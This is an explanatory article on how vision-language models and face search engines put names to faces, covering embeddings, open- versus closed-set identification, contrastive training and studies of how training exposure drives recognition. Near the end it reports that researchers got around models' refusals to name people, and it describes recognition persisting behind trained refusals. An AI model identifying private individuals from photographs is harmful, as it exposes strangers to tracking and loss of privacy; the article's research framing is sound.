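# Naming a face from memory or by search: vision-language models and face search engines

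## Two ways to put a name to a face

General assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT accept photographs as well as typed questions. Whether such an assistant can name a stranger in a photograph depends on where the name could come from. The model inside the assistant may have learnt to recognise the person during training, from pictures that appeared beside the person's name. Or a program may compare the face with a stored collection of faces and take the name from the record or web page linked to the matching face. Both methods take a picture and return a name, but they can identify different people and make different kinds of errors.

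Some people want assistants to name faces. Blind users who tested an early assistant with vision asked for information about the faces of people they met, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), and OpenAI planned to allow descriptions of people without names. The opposing concern is that a name can lead to much more personal information. Lacsina, in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*, reported in September 2026 that the face search company Clearview AI was testing a tool that starts from a face match and looks for the person's possible addresses, employers and social media accounts.

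### Models, embeddings and galleries

A vision-language model is trained on images and text together. CLIP, an early and much-studied example from OpenAI, scores how well a piece of text fits a picture but does not write text itself. Given a photograph and the two texts "an image of a horse" and "an image of a dog", it picks the better fit. In *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022) explain that one network turns the photograph into a list of numbers, and a second network turns each text into another list. CLIP then chooses the text whose list points in the direction closest to that of the photograph's list. These lists are called embeddings, and they are built so that similar items lie close together. If the texts name people instead of animals, CLIP becomes a crude tool for naming faces.

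GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, belongs to the other main kind of vision-language model, which answers questions about a photograph in sentences. General assistants are built around this kind of model. It composes its answer word by word, so it can write a name without being given a list of candidate texts.

Dedicated face recognition software also relies on embeddings, but of faces alone. Developers train these systems so that two pictures of the same person give similar numbers despite changes in pose, lighting and expression. *Parametric Multimodal User Memory* (2026), a paper on giving software agents a memory for people, describes a very simple example of face recognition. An agent has met ten people and has to remember an eleventh from a single photo. An encoder turns the photo into 512 numbers, and the program adds them to a table as a new row, next to a marker that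 stands for the person. This step involves no training. When another photo of the same person arrives, a year later and in different light, the program compares the new photo's numbers with the eleven rows.

That table is a gallery, the stored set of faces that a system compares with a new picture. Researchers call the new picture the probe. A gallery may hold eleven people or many millions, and whoever runs it can add or delete a row at any time.

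### Verification, closed-set identification and open-set identification

"Face recognition" covers three tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. Phillips, Grother and Micheals (2011) pair each task with a plain question in *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition*.

Verification means checking whether a person is who they claim to be. A traveller lays a passport on a reader at the border, and the gate compares the passport photograph with the face in front of the camera. More generally, it means deciding whether two photographs show the same person, which involves no search.

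Closed-set identification means matching a face to a name on a list that is assumed to include the right person. For example, a school might have a labelled portrait of every pupil in a class of thirty and an unlabelled picture of one of them. The system only has to pick the most similar portrait.

Open-set identification checks whether a face belongs to anyone on a known list. For example, a guard might have a watch list of twenty people and a camera pointed at a street. Almost nobody who walks past is on the list, so the system must return "unknown" most of the time.

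In all three tasks, the system computes a similarity score for each pair of faces, with higher scores for more similar faces. Open-set identification must also allow the answer "unknown", so the operator sets a threshold, usually written τ. The system correctly identifies a person in the gallery only if that person's score is both the highest and at least τ. For a person who is not in the gallery, a false alarm occurs if any score reaches τ. Raising τ reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more people who are in the gallery. Phillips and colleagues treat closed-set identification as the special case in which every probe has a match in the gallery and τ is minus infinity, so the system always answers.

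A system that always answers can mislead when it is given a face it cannot identify. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), a large evaluation by the US standards institute, describes how investigators searching with crime scene photographs set the similarity threshold to zero, request a fixed number of candidates, and have a human examiner judge the list. The search returns a full list even if the person in the photograph was never enrolled in the database.

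Academic tests have often avoided this difficulty. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) points out that closed-set tests are common in benchmarks because the people who build the galleries make sure they include everyone who appears in a probe. Günther, Cruz and Rudd (2017), in *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition*, object that this assumption doesn't hold for real systems, where only a fraction of the faces belong to enrolled people. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) aims to train a separate classifier solely to predict whether the person in the probe is in the gallery.

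The same distinction applies to vision-language models. OpenAI measured how accurately GPT-4V identified people by having it choose from five options. This is closed-set identification, and random guessing would be right one time in five. CLIP also does closed-set identification, since it picks the best match among the names it is given, even if the photograph shows someone else. A user who uploads a picture of a stranger and asks who it is supplies no list. This is an open-set task, in which "I don't know" is often the only correct reply, so a good multiple-choice score does not carry over to it directly.

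### Learnt beforehand, or looked up

Parametric recognition means naming a person from what a model learnt in training, without looking anything up. The model holds this knowledge in its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model answers. The term comes from work on text. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) distinguishes the facts that a language model carries in its parameters from "non-parametric" memory outside them. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024) similarly distinguishes knowledge encoded in weights from knowledge stored explicitly, where a program can access it directly. Some writers now use the word more broadly. *Learning to Remember* (2026), for instance, also counts the temporary caches that a model fills during a conversation as parametric memory. The narrower sense is more useful for faces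 because it separates what the model learnt in training from a photograph that the user has just uploaded.

Face search compares a face with a gallery, an index of faces that a company has collected from web pages, and returns the matching pages. PimEyes' *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search* describes how a customer uploads a photo, waits a few seconds, and looks through pictures of the face with the source of each match.

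Unlike face search, parametric recognition requires the model to have learnt the person during training. Pictures that were published after the training data were collected, or that the developers did not collect, do not help. The name also comes without a source, because nobody can trace the answer to a particular photograph by inspecting the weights. *Learning to Remember* describes parametric memory in general as less transparent than the alternative and harder to edit safely.

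A face search engine needs no prior training on a particular person to help a user name them. It needs one indexed picture of the person and a page that gives their name, because it returns pages and the user has to find the name there. If the only match is an uncaptioned group photograph on a running club's site, the user learns where the stranger runs, which may already be harmful, but not the stranger's name. The user can still open the page and check whether the match is any good.

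### Four invented people

Four made-up people help distinguish the cases. The first is a head of state, whose face appears next to her name in a vast number of news pictures. The second is a regional actor named in about a dozen captions, mostly in local newspapers and theatre programmes. The third is a teacher with one photograph online, on her school's staff page, with her name printed underneath. The fourth is a person with no photograph online.

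| Person | Could a model name the face from its weights? | Could a face search lead to the name? |
|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Yes, with any broad collection of web data | Yes |
| Regional actor | Perhaps, if the training data included the captioned pictures and a dozen are enough | Yes, if the engine has indexed one of them |
| Teacher | Only if the training data included the staff page and one picture is enough | Yes, if the engine has indexed the staff page |
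| Person with no photograph online | No | No |

These entries cover what is possible in principle, not how often either method succeeds in practice. The two methods differ most in the teacher's case. One good portrait with a name beneath it is close to ideal for a face search, but it gives a vision-language model very little to learn from, because the model relies on repetition across an enormous collection.

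Neither method can identify the fourth person by face alone, because no picture of them is available for a model to learn from or a search engine to index. A closed database, such as a passport office's, may hold a photograph, but neither a general assistant nor a web face search has access to it. Either method might still produce a name. A search engine could return the page of somebody who looks similar, and a model could give a fabricated name, meaning one with no basis in memory or evidence.

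### Public figures and private individuals

A private individual here means someone who is not a public figure and has few or no captioned photographs online, though both criteria are matters of degree.

Lawyers have long had to decide who counts as a public figure, mostly in disputes over defamation and privacy. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished people so prominent that they are public figures "for all purposes" from the more common kind, who have pushed themselves forward in a particular controversy. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe starts its definition with "persons holding public office and/or using public resources". Read literally, that phrase might include a teacher on a state salary. *Status of person public interest*, an online human rights guide from inimoigustegiid.ee, links a person's status to both their public functions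 and how recognisable they are.

The legal tests therefore look largely at a person's role. The other half of the definition, the number of captioned photographs of the person, is the half that matters for what a model can have learnt from its training data. A senior tax official holds public office but may never have appeared in a newspaper. Hundreds of captioned pictures may exist of a student whose prank became known around the world, even though the student has no public role.

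The actor and the teacher fall between the clear cases. An actor is a public person on most accounts, and ours expects strangers in his home town to recognise him. With only a dozen captions, though, he may be closer to the teacher than to the head of state in how likely a model is to name him. The teacher is a private individual by any ordinary standard, but unlike the fourth person she has one captioned photograph, so a face search could find her. OpenAI also used more than two classes when it tested GPT-4V: celebrities, public servants and politicians, "semi-private" individuals, and private individuals. It used pictures of its own employees for the last two. An employee who speaks at conferences and one who has never put a picture online would be very different test cases.

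### The argument

In 2023, before OpenAI released image analysis widely, its policy researcher Sandhini Agarwal described what the model could do with faces. According to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*, she said that it could identify mainly public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page, and that it was less comprehensive than Clearview AI or PimEyes. It could recognise the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not other people who worked there. This was a company's account of one early model, and the article gives no measurements to go with it. Still, it suggests a general argument that an assistant without a search tool cannot name ordinary people:

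1. A model can name a face from its weights only if the face and the name occurred together in its training data often enough.
2. For private individuals they did not.
3. Nothing else in the picture supplies the name.
4. The assistant has no tool with which to look the person up.

Therefore the assistant cannot name a private individual.

Premises 1 and 2 together rule out parametric recognition, but the argument depends on what counts as "often enough". This is a matter of exposure, the number of training images that show a person together with that person's name. The teacher would be at risk if one such image were enough, and even the actor would be safe if it took thousands. Developers mostly keep their training data secret, so outsiders often use visibility, meaning how much about a person can be found online, as a rough stand-in for exposure. Premise 2 is compatible with private individuals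 being in the data. Hintersdorf and colleagues stress that collections scraped from the web often contain people's names, addresses and even medical details, and that the people concerned never consented. The teacher's staff page may well be there, but under premise 2 one such page, or a few, is too little exposure to meet the condition in premise 1.

Premise 3 is about the photograph, not the face. A name badge would make it false, even for the person with no photograph online, and a uniform or a shop sign might narrow down who the person could be. Premise 4 is about the product around the model, so the same model can satisfy it in one application and violate it in another, depending on what the developer has connected.

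The argument also depends on the user supplying one photograph and nothing else. If the user adds a second photograph labelled with a name, the assistant has a gallery of one image, and the task becomes verification.

An assistant that declines to name the teacher has not shown that it is unable to, because a model can be trained to refuse whether or not it could answer. OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse requests of this type. If an assistant does give a name, that by itself is weak evidence that it can identify the person. Agarwal warned, as Deccan Herald reported, that the model might invent a name for somebody "on the threshold of being famous", or give one technology executive the name of another. An invented name will occasionally be right, particularly if it is a common one. The argument allows for such lucky guesses, since "cannot" here means that the assistant has nothing better than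 luck to go on.

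## How a trained model comes to link faces with names

OpenAI trained CLIP on a single task, matching pictures with the text that accompanied them on the web. CLIP can name people only because that text often contains names. Nobody had to mark the faces or identify them for the model. According to Hintersdorf and colleagues, the original model learnt from about 400 million image-text pairs, which OpenAI has not made public.

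### How captions attach names to faces

Researchers call the method contrastive training because the model learns by comparing right pairings of images and captions with wrong ones. It works through the data in batches. Real batches are large, but this example uses only four captioned images: a head of state at a summit, a brown dog, a bridge at dusk and an actor on a stage.

1. The image encoder turns the four pictures into four embeddings.
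2. The text encoder turns the four captions into four more embeddings of the same length.
3. The program computes the similarity of every picture to every caption. Of the sixteen scores, four belong to true pairs and twelve to mismatches.
4. The program adjusts the weights of both encoders slightly, so that the true pairs score higher and the mismatches lower.

The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. For an image embedding u and a text embedding v, it is

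c = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of the lists' lengths when drawn as arrows. If u were (3, 4) and v were (4, 3), the score would be 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The score is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

In the batch of four, the encoders can distinguish a summit from a dog or a bridge without learning who anybody is. The face becomes useful when a batch contains several politicians at lecterns and only the names in the captions distinguish them. Over a whole training run, the head of state appears in thousands of pictures, with different clothes, backgrounds and companions. Those image-caption pairs have her face and her name in common, so a model that links the two makes fewer matching errors. The trained model then gives a new photograph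 of her face an embedding close to that of a text containing her name.

The same reasoning suggests why one picture helps so little. Suppose the teacher's staff page reads "Anna Berg, Year 4 teacher" under a portrait taken in a classroom. The model can match the text to the portrait using the word "teacher" and the classroom, without learning anything about her face. If the data include other women called Anna Berg, training also links the name to their faces. A captioned group photograph is harder still, because a single image and caption don't reliably show which face goes with which name. Hintersdorf and colleagues nevertheless conclude that vision-language models can learn to link a face with a name from a few pictures.

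A model also learns to associate people with things other than their names. Hintersdorf and colleagues describe earlier research that found a "Jesus Christ neuron" in CLIP, a unit that responds to pictures of Jesus and also to crosses and crowns of thorns. A model that produces the right name may therefore have relied partly on things that usually appear with the person.

### The naming formula

When CLIP compares a photograph with a list of names, each in a short text such as "a photo of" followed by the name, a formula called the softmax turns the similarities into shares that add up to 100%:

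P(name i) = exp(s × cᵢ) / [exp(s × c₁) + exp(s × c₂) + … + exp(s × cₙ)]

Here exp is the exponential function, n is the number of names, and s is a scale factor, which is 100 in CLIP. Training uses the same formula, with the captions in the batch in place of the names. The scale factor matters because the similarities usually differ by only a few hundredths. When s is 100, a name whose similarity is 0.01 higher than another's is 2.7 times as likely, and one whose similarity is 0.05 higher is about 148 times as likely.

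The following similarities are invented, but the shares follow from the formula.

| | First name | Second name | Third name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar face, similarity | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Familiar face, share | 99.1% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Unfamiliar face, similarity | 0.231 | 0.230 | 0.229 |
| Unfamiliar face, share | 37% | 33% | 30% |

For the unfamiliar face, no name fits noticeably better than the others, but one still ranks first. A program that printed only the top name would give an equally definite answer for both faces.

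Printing the share as well would be of limited help, because the formula compares candidates only with each other. A high share means that a name fits much better than the others on the list, which can be true of a wrong name. If the user deletes the right name from the list for the familiar face, similarities of 0.25 and 0.24 remain, and the formula gives the second name 73%. If a stranger's apparent age and origin happen to suit one of the names, the similarities might be 0.26, 0.22 and 0.21. That name then gets about 98%, although the model has never encountered the person.

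Hintersdorf and colleagues deal with this by testing CLIP repeatedly. They give it several photographs of one person and a long list of possible names, and phrase the text containing each name in several ways. For each phrasing, they take the name that CLIP chose for most of the photographs. If that name is correct for enough phrasings, they infer that the person was in the training data. CLIP might guess the right name once by luck, but it is unlikely to do so across different photographs and phrasings. The argument's first premise relies on the same kind of inference, from a model's ability to name someone to the pictures it was trained on.

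OpenAI tested CLIP on pictures of celebrities when it introduced the model in 2021. *The Phantom Menace* (Caldarella, Mancini and colleagues, 2024) reports that CLIP chose the right name for 59.2% of the pictures when given 100 candidates and for 43.3% when given 1,000. Random guessing would have scored 1% and 0.1%. This was a striking result at the time for a model without any special training on faces. But the test was the easiest version of the task, because the people were famous and the right name was always on the list (closed-set identification), and accuracy still fell by 16 percentage points when the list grew tenfold.

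### How an assistant writes a name without a list

A general assistant has to produce the name itself. The open models that Caldarella and colleagues describe typically combine three parts. A vision encoder, often trained the way CLIP was, turns the photograph into a series of embeddings. A connecting module, which can be as simple as a single layer, converts these into input that the language model accepts. The language model then uses both the picture and the user's question to write a reply in small pieces of text called tokens.

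At each step, the language model still uses a softmax to compute a share for every token in its vocabulary, and the program picks one of the likely tokens. Because these tokens are fragments of text, the model can spell out a name that belongs to no real person. It can also write "I don't know who this is", which CLIP cannot do unless the user adds such an option. Whether it does so depends on how well training has taught it to recognise when it lacks the answer. After "This is", a first name may be likely even for a stranger's face, and after a first name a surname is likely. The model can therefore fabricate a name without any stored link between the face and the name.

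### Where the link is stored

Developers of open models have tried to keep names out of the later stages of training, in which the connecting module learns to translate between pictures and words. Caldarella and colleagues tested whether this stops the finished models from naming people. They collected 50 pictures each of 500 celebrities and removed any in which software could read the person's name. They then asked five models 30 differently worded questions and counted an answer as correct if it contained the celebrity's name.

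When asked who the person in the picture was, the five models gave the right name for between 4.1% and 7.8% of the pictures on average. When told that the person was a celebrity, they did so for 4.6% to 9.6%. When asked only to describe the picture, they included the name for at most 1.4%. These rates are far below CLIP's 59.2%, but the tasks are hardly comparable, since the five models had no list of names to choose from. The results also varied widely between people, with the models identifying some celebrities easily and others almost never.

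Three of the five models, two versions of LLaVA and PaliGemma, were later trained on fully anonymised data. The training data for the other two, both versions of BLIP-2, included about 2,000 captions naming the tested celebrities, out of more than 114 million. Including these names made no clear difference. The highest rate, 9.6%, came from LLaVA-1.5, whose later training data contained no names.

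So these models must have acquired the link earlier. The language model had learnt many names from text, but text alone does not show what people look like. The connecting module had learnt to translate pictures into words, but from examples without names. Only the vision encoder had learnt from pictures and names together, but it cannot produce text. The most natural explanation is that the encoder gives a celebrity's pictures a distinctive embedding, the connecting module passes it on using general translation rules learnt from other material, and the language model supplies the name. How the language model gets from the embedding to the name is an open question, as Caldarella and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that a small number of neurons may hold each association, but did not test this.

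They also counted how often each celebrity's name occurs in the captions of LAION-5B, the largest open collection of image-text pairs, and found that this count correlated strongly with how often the models gave the name. This fits the explanation but cannot show how much each part contributes, because names that appear often in picture captions also appear often in the books and web pages from which language models learn.

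Deleting a row removes a person from a gallery, but a vision-language model has no such row, and cleaning up the last stage of its training comes too late. Caldarella and colleagues discuss adding noise to the encoder's output and training the model further to remove the identities it has learned. They are unsure whether the further training would work and warn that it could damage the model's other abilities.

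It is less clear how much the models relied on faces. The researchers cut the celebrities out of their surroundings and placed them in front of landscapes, which lowered the success rate by only about one percentage point on average. This suggests that the models did not depend on settings such as a football pitch or a red carpet. But covering the faces with a coarse mosaic of ten by ten blocks also had little effect. LLaVA-1.5 went from 9.6% to 8.8%, and one version of BLIP-2 rose from 4.6% to 6.4%. These small shifts mean little, because the first figure in each pair is an average over six phrasings and the second comes from a single phrasing. Still, a model that relied on the details of the face should have lost much more. Hair, build and clothing may have been enough in many cases, or the mosaic may have left enough colour and shape for the models to use. The experiment is therefore good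 evidence that models link names to how famous people look, but weaker evidence that they can do so from the face alone.

### Recognition when nobody asks for a name

The evidence so far consists of names that models wrote down, but a model might also recognise somebody and use that knowledge without naming the person. Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats*, where they asked six vision-language models to estimate the age of the person in a photograph and reply with a single number.

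One of their examples is a picture of the actor Will Smith at 32. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, estimated his age at 50, close to his real age when the model's training data ended. The estimate stayed the same when the researchers added heavy noise to the picture, but the same noise changed the estimate for a person the model could not recognize. The model seems to have identified the actor and recalled his age instead of estimating it from his appearance, which the researchers call the identity shortcut.

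To measure the average effect of recognition on age estimates, they needed to estimate what a model would have answered if it had not recognised the person. For this they used MiVOLO, a dedicated age estimator that had probably seen few or no celebrities in training. They compared each model's estimates with MiVOLO's for two sets of celebrity pictures, one chosen at random and one in which the model had correctly named the person in a separate query. The effect of recognition is how much wider the gap between the two estimators is for the recognised people. For Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the gap was 3.03 years for random pictures and 4.48 years for recognised people, so the effect was 1.45 years.

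| Model | Measured effect of recognition, in years |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.45 |
| Gemma 3 | 1.16 |
| QwenVL 2.5 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.27 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.07 |

Only the first two effects stand out clearly from the margins of error. The method could understate the effect, because the random pictures came from the same celebrity collection and a model may have recognised some of those people too. Imgrund and colleagues think this explains the result for Qwen 3.5, which they believe tries to identify nearly everyone in the collection, rightly or wrongly. The method could also overstate the effect if recognised celebrities differ from the rest in some way that makes their age hard to judge, such as make-up. The check on who counted as recognised was also fairly light. The pictures had no name labels, so the researchers asked the model for a name, asked it in a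 fresh conversation whether that name was right, and verified ten cases by hand.

In a second experiment, the researchers altered the models' activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes a picture. They averaged the activations for people a model recognised and for people it did not, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that separates "known" from "unknown". Shifting the activations towards "unknown" during the age task reduced the average error by 10.8% across five open models and two sets of photographs. Instructions in the prompt to ignore who the person was had made no difference. This result suggests that recognition may still influence the rest of the answer when an instruction or a trained refusal keeps the name out of it.

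In a set of 200 pictures that the researchers took from a video platform, 17.7% produced activations in Qwen 3.5 that looked like those for a known person, and 10.9% did so in Gemma 4. The researchers treat everyone in this set as unknown to the models, so they interpret these cases as a model mistaking a stranger for somebody famous, which would explain some fabricated names. In Gemma 3, however, photographs of ordinary people produced no "known" activations, yet pushing the model towards "unknown" lowered its error on them by 25%, the largest improvement of any model. The push must therefore change more than recognition, at least in that model, so the average improvement of 10.8% overstates how much error mistaken recognition alone caused.

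### Remembering a photograph or recognising a face

A model that names the people in a famous photograph may have recognised their faces, memorised the whole photograph, or recognised the event and linked it to the people who attended. The difference matters for private individuals because someone trying to identify a stranger usually has a new snapshot that was not in any model's training data.

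In *Mandela-Bench*, Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) took 132 well-known images and replaced the face of a public figure in each with a computer-generated face that belongs to nobody, leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. They then asked 36 models who was in the picture and told them to say so if they could not identify someone. Six models named the original person for at least half of the images. The highest rate was 72.7%, and Kimi-K3, a large open model, reached 62.1%. The models cannot have got these names from the person's face, because it had been removed.

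Some of the models could detect that the face was wrong when shown it alone. The researchers cropped out the original face and the replacement and asked whether each was the named person. Kimi-K3 accepted the original and rejected the replacement in 55 of 119 cases. But when shown the complete edited photographs from those 55 cases, it judged 63.6% of them authentic. The familiar scene evidently outweighed a difference in the face that the model could detect. This is strong evidence that naming people in a famous photograph is not the same as recognising their faces, and it casts some doubt on every test that uses celebrity pictures from the web, including the one by Caldarella and colleagues.

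Edits of the opposite kind give evidence that models also recognise faces in pictures they cannot remember. The researchers inserted public figures into scenes where they could not have been, such as George Orwell, who died in 1950, among the photographers at the 1986 World Cup final. No such photograph existed before the edit, and the setting does not suggest Orwell, so a model that names him must be going by his appearance. The researchers used 145 pictures with an edit of this kind away from the main figure, and asked models whether the people, the event and the era were consistent with known facts. Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly identified the person who did not belong in 35.2% of the pictures, and in 46.2% when the researchers cropped the picture to make the famous scene harder to recognise. None of the other 35 models got above 20% in either version. Kimi-K3 did so in 3.4% of the full pictures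 and 12.4% of the cropped ones.

These low figures probably understate how well the models recognise faces. The question was about authenticity, so a model had to notice a person at the edge of the picture, recognise them and mention the name without being asked. Some of the inserted faces may also have been poor likenesses. The researchers inserted 435 named people across the whole benchmark, and their software found a face clear enough to compare with a reference portrait in only 265 cases. However, they had used only people Kimi-K3 could name from a portrait with no surrounding scene. Kimi-K3 therefore had the knowledge it needed to name every one of them, but rarely used it in a new setting.

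The results for people clearly show that a model can name someone from a scene without the face. They give less clear evidence of how well a model can name someone from the face alone, because Bao and colleagues never asked the models to name a well-known person in an ordinary new photograph. Everyone they tested was also a public figure with many pictures online. A snapshot of the teacher at a bus stop contains no famous scene, so a model could name her only if it had learned to link her face itself with her name.

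## How recognition depends on the number of pictures in the training data

According to the argument's first premise, a model can name a face from its weights only if the face and the name occurred together in training often enough. If "often enough" meant a fixed number for everybody, such as 200 captioned pictures, the premise would be simple to apply, because only people with fewer pictures would be safe from being named. But if recognition improves gradually with each extra picture, no number is safe, and we can use the premise only to judge who is more likely to be named.

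### Accuracy for people with few and many photographs

In *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) had CLIP choose each person's name from a list. CLIP's training data are secret, so they grouped people by how many pictures each has in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a research collection of news photographs, as a stand-in for how many are in the training data.

| Pictures of the person in LFW | Right name, CLIP alone | Right name, face recognition embedding converted for CLIP |
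|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 11.6% |
| 2–3 | 28.7% | 22.1% |
| 4–10 | 39.4% | 28.9% |
| 11–50 | 51.3% | 34.4% |
| 51 or more | 87.1% | 95.2% |

Accuracy rises at every step and does not fall to zero in any row. For CLIP alone, each of the first three steps multiplies the number of pictures by roughly 2.5 to 4 and adds 11 to 13 percentage points. The increase in the last row is larger, but that row has no upper limit on the number of pictures and includes few people, since only a handful in LFW have more than 50 pictures.

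The paper does not give the number of names on the list for this test, but two controls show that the 16.0% in the top row is far above chance. When the researchers fed randomly scrambled embeddings to CLIP's naming step, it chose the right name for 0.0% of the LFW pictures. With unconverted face recognition embeddings, it was right for 0.1%.

That row describes the less photographed people in a collection of newsworthy people, not people with only one picture on the web. Somebody who appears once in LFW was in the news at least once and may have hundreds of captioned pictures elsewhere, so most people in that row probably had more exposure than the teacher with her single staff portrait.

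The right-hand column helps with a doubt left over from the tests on celebrities, which was whether models link names to faces or to hair, clothes and famous scenes. For this column, the photograph goes first to KPRPE, a dedicated face recognition model that learnt from faces and identity labels and has no knowledge of names. It turns the face into an embedding, a, and a simple formula converts this into an estimate of the embedding that CLIP would have produced:

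c = (a − mₐ)W + m_c

Here mₐ and m_c are the average embeddings in the two systems, and W is a grid of weights. The researchers chose the W that made the formula work best on photographs of other people, without using any names. CLIP then compares the result, which comes from KPRPE's embedding of the face, with its own embeddings of the candidate names.

On CFP, a set of 500 celebrities, this combination chose the right name for 61.0% of the pictures, compared with 88.7% for CLIP alone and 0.2% for random guessing. KPRPE's numbers preserve some general appearance, such as apparent age and hair colour, but those would only narrow 500 names down to a few dozen. Much of the information CLIP has learned about celebrities must therefore be linked to the face itself.

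When Rubab and colleagues extended the list of names from 500 to 4,000, the combined system's accuracy fell surprisingly little, from 61.0% to 49.5%, although a random guess became eight times less likely to be right.

Having to reject unknown people reduced accuracy more. The researchers put only half of the test celebrities on the list and accepted the best-scoring name only if its score passed a threshold. When they set the threshold so that 1% of the unlisted people received a name, CLIP correctly named 55.5% of the listed people. At 10%, it correctly named 83.7%. The combined system correctly named 24.6% and 57.1% at the same two rates.

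When most faces belong to strangers, a false alarm rate of 1% can still produce more wrong names than correct ones. Among 1,000 photographs of which ten show a listed person, CLIP at the stricter setting would give about five or six correct names and ten wrong ones. These results are for celebrities whom CLIP recognizes well. The researchers did not run the rejection test separately for people with few pictures in the training data, whose scores would presumably be harder to tell from a stranger's.

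### Training a model on one picture of each person

LFW counts are only a proxy for exposure, but Hintersdorf and colleagues could examine the training data. They used CLIP models that others had trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs, and searched all the captions for people's names. For each person, they asked CLIP to choose from 1,000 candidate names, using up to 30 photographs and 21 phrasings. They counted a person as recognised if the right name was the most frequent answer for at least one phrasing.

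Finding people who were missing from the data was difficult. The researchers first looked up 507 actors, and all of them were in it. They then picked 18 European performers, hoping that English-language websites had not covered them, but ten were in the data too. The final test had 144 people named in fewer than 300 captions each and only eight named in none.

The smallest of three models recognised 69.1% of the people in the data, and the largest recognised 80.6%. None of the models recognised anyone who was not in the data. Among people with 25 to 50 captions, the largest model recognised about three in five. The groups averaged about a dozen people each, so one person could shift a group's result by several percentage points.

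The paper also gives examples of names that were very rare in the 400 million captions. The model recognised the German television performers Guido Cantz and Bettina Lamprecht, whose names each occurred in two captions, and Max Giermann, whose name occurred in four. It did not recognise Bernhard Hoëcker, whose name occurred in none. The researchers chose these three successes from the model's correct answers, so they show that recognition at such low counts is possible, but not how common it is.

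In a more controlled experiment, Hintersdorf and colleagues started from CC3M, a smaller collection of 2.8 million image-text pairs. Its makers had replaced people's names in the captions with general words such as "actor", so a model trained on it should learn hardly any names. Hintersdorf and colleagues added captioned pictures of 100 celebrities, kept another 100 out, and trained CLIP models from scratch. They repeated this with 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 75 pictures of each person.

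One of these models recognised 96.6% of the people added to its training data when there were 75 pictures of each person, about two-thirds with ten pictures, and 24.9% with one. In the runs with 75 pictures, the test wrongly counted fewer than 2% of the people left out of the training data as recognised, so luck is unlikely to explain the 24.9%.

This is the best evidence that one picture can be enough, because the researchers set the exposure themselves. But several features of the experiment made recognition easier than it would be for a user with a snapshot of a stranger:

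- The model went through the whole collection 50 times, so it met the "single" picture 50 times.
- That picture competed with 2.8 million others, where a large commercial model learns from hundreds of millions or billions.
- The testers had up to 30 photographs of the person, and the right name was always among the 1,000 candidates.
- Getting the name right under one phrasing out of 21 was enough.

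The size of the collection may matter less than it seems to. The largest model recognised three in five of the people with 25 to 50 captions in LAION-400M. Ten pictures among CC3M's 2.8 million make up the same share as about 1,400 among LAION-400M's 400 million, so these people should have been almost unrecognisable if recognition depended only on share. The comparison is rough, because the model was bigger than the ones trained on CC3M and the people were different, but it suggests that a few pictures of a person can still have an effect in a much larger collection.

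### Choosing among a million names

Both of these tests used fairly short lists of names. Webster and Furon set CLIP a much harder task in *Multi-modal Identity Extraction*. They combined the names of about 8,000 people in VGGFace2, a research collection with several hundred photographs of each person on average, with roughly a million other names from Wikipedia's category of living people. CLIP had to find the right name among all of them or give none.

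The method gives a name only if it comes up much more often across a person's photographs than the second most common name, and otherwise gives none. For a person the model knows, one name usually comes up far more often than the others. When several names have similar counts, often because they share a first name or surname, the most common one is usually wrong.

They report how many people they could name at a given precision, which is the share of names given that are correct. At 99.5% precision, or one wrong name in 200, the best model named about 33% of the people. This fell to about 19% with only ten photographs of each person instead of several hundred. Other models trained on the same data did much worse at this precision, and one named only 0.65%. At 95% precision the models were much closer, naming between about 39% and 47% with all the photographs. Bigger models did not do consistently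 better. Hintersdorf and colleagues had found an advantage for bigger models trained on LAION-400M, but none for those trained on CC3M.

These results show that CLIP can name people without choosing from a short list. They provide much less evidence about private individuals. Everybody in VGGFace2 is a public figure with many photographs online, and Webster and Furon counted a person as present in the training data only if the name occurred in more than ten captions. About 7,000 people met this threshold and about 1,000 did not. The regional actor, with his dozen captions, would barely count as present. The teacher would count as absent, and if the model had named her correctly, the researchers would have recorded an error.

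Hintersdorf and colleagues had found no false positives, but they had tested only eight absent people. Webster and Furon reran the test with about 1,000. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test detected between 45% and 55% of the people who were present, and at 0.25% it detected between 14% and 21%. Some of the false positives came from people whose ethnicity was rare among the candidate names, because CLIP could then pick the right name from appearance alone. Others may have been real recognition of people with ten captions or fewer.

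### What general assistants could suggest

Webster and Furon also tested vision-language models that write their answers. They gave each model one photograph of each of 4,000 people from the same collection and collected about ten suggested names per person. Some of the models normally refuse to name people, which the researchers got around. They then mixed the suggestions with 10,000 other names and used CLIP to pick out the right one.

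| Model | Right name among the suggestions | Names extracted at 95% precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.5% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2-72B | 22.8% | 13.1% |
| Pixtral-12B | 8.4% | 4.9% |

GPT-4o's 52.5% is high for a model given a single photograph and no list of names to choose from, and it shows that a model may be able to recognize many people it refuses to name. All four models date from 2024, so these figures don't establish the limits of current assistants.

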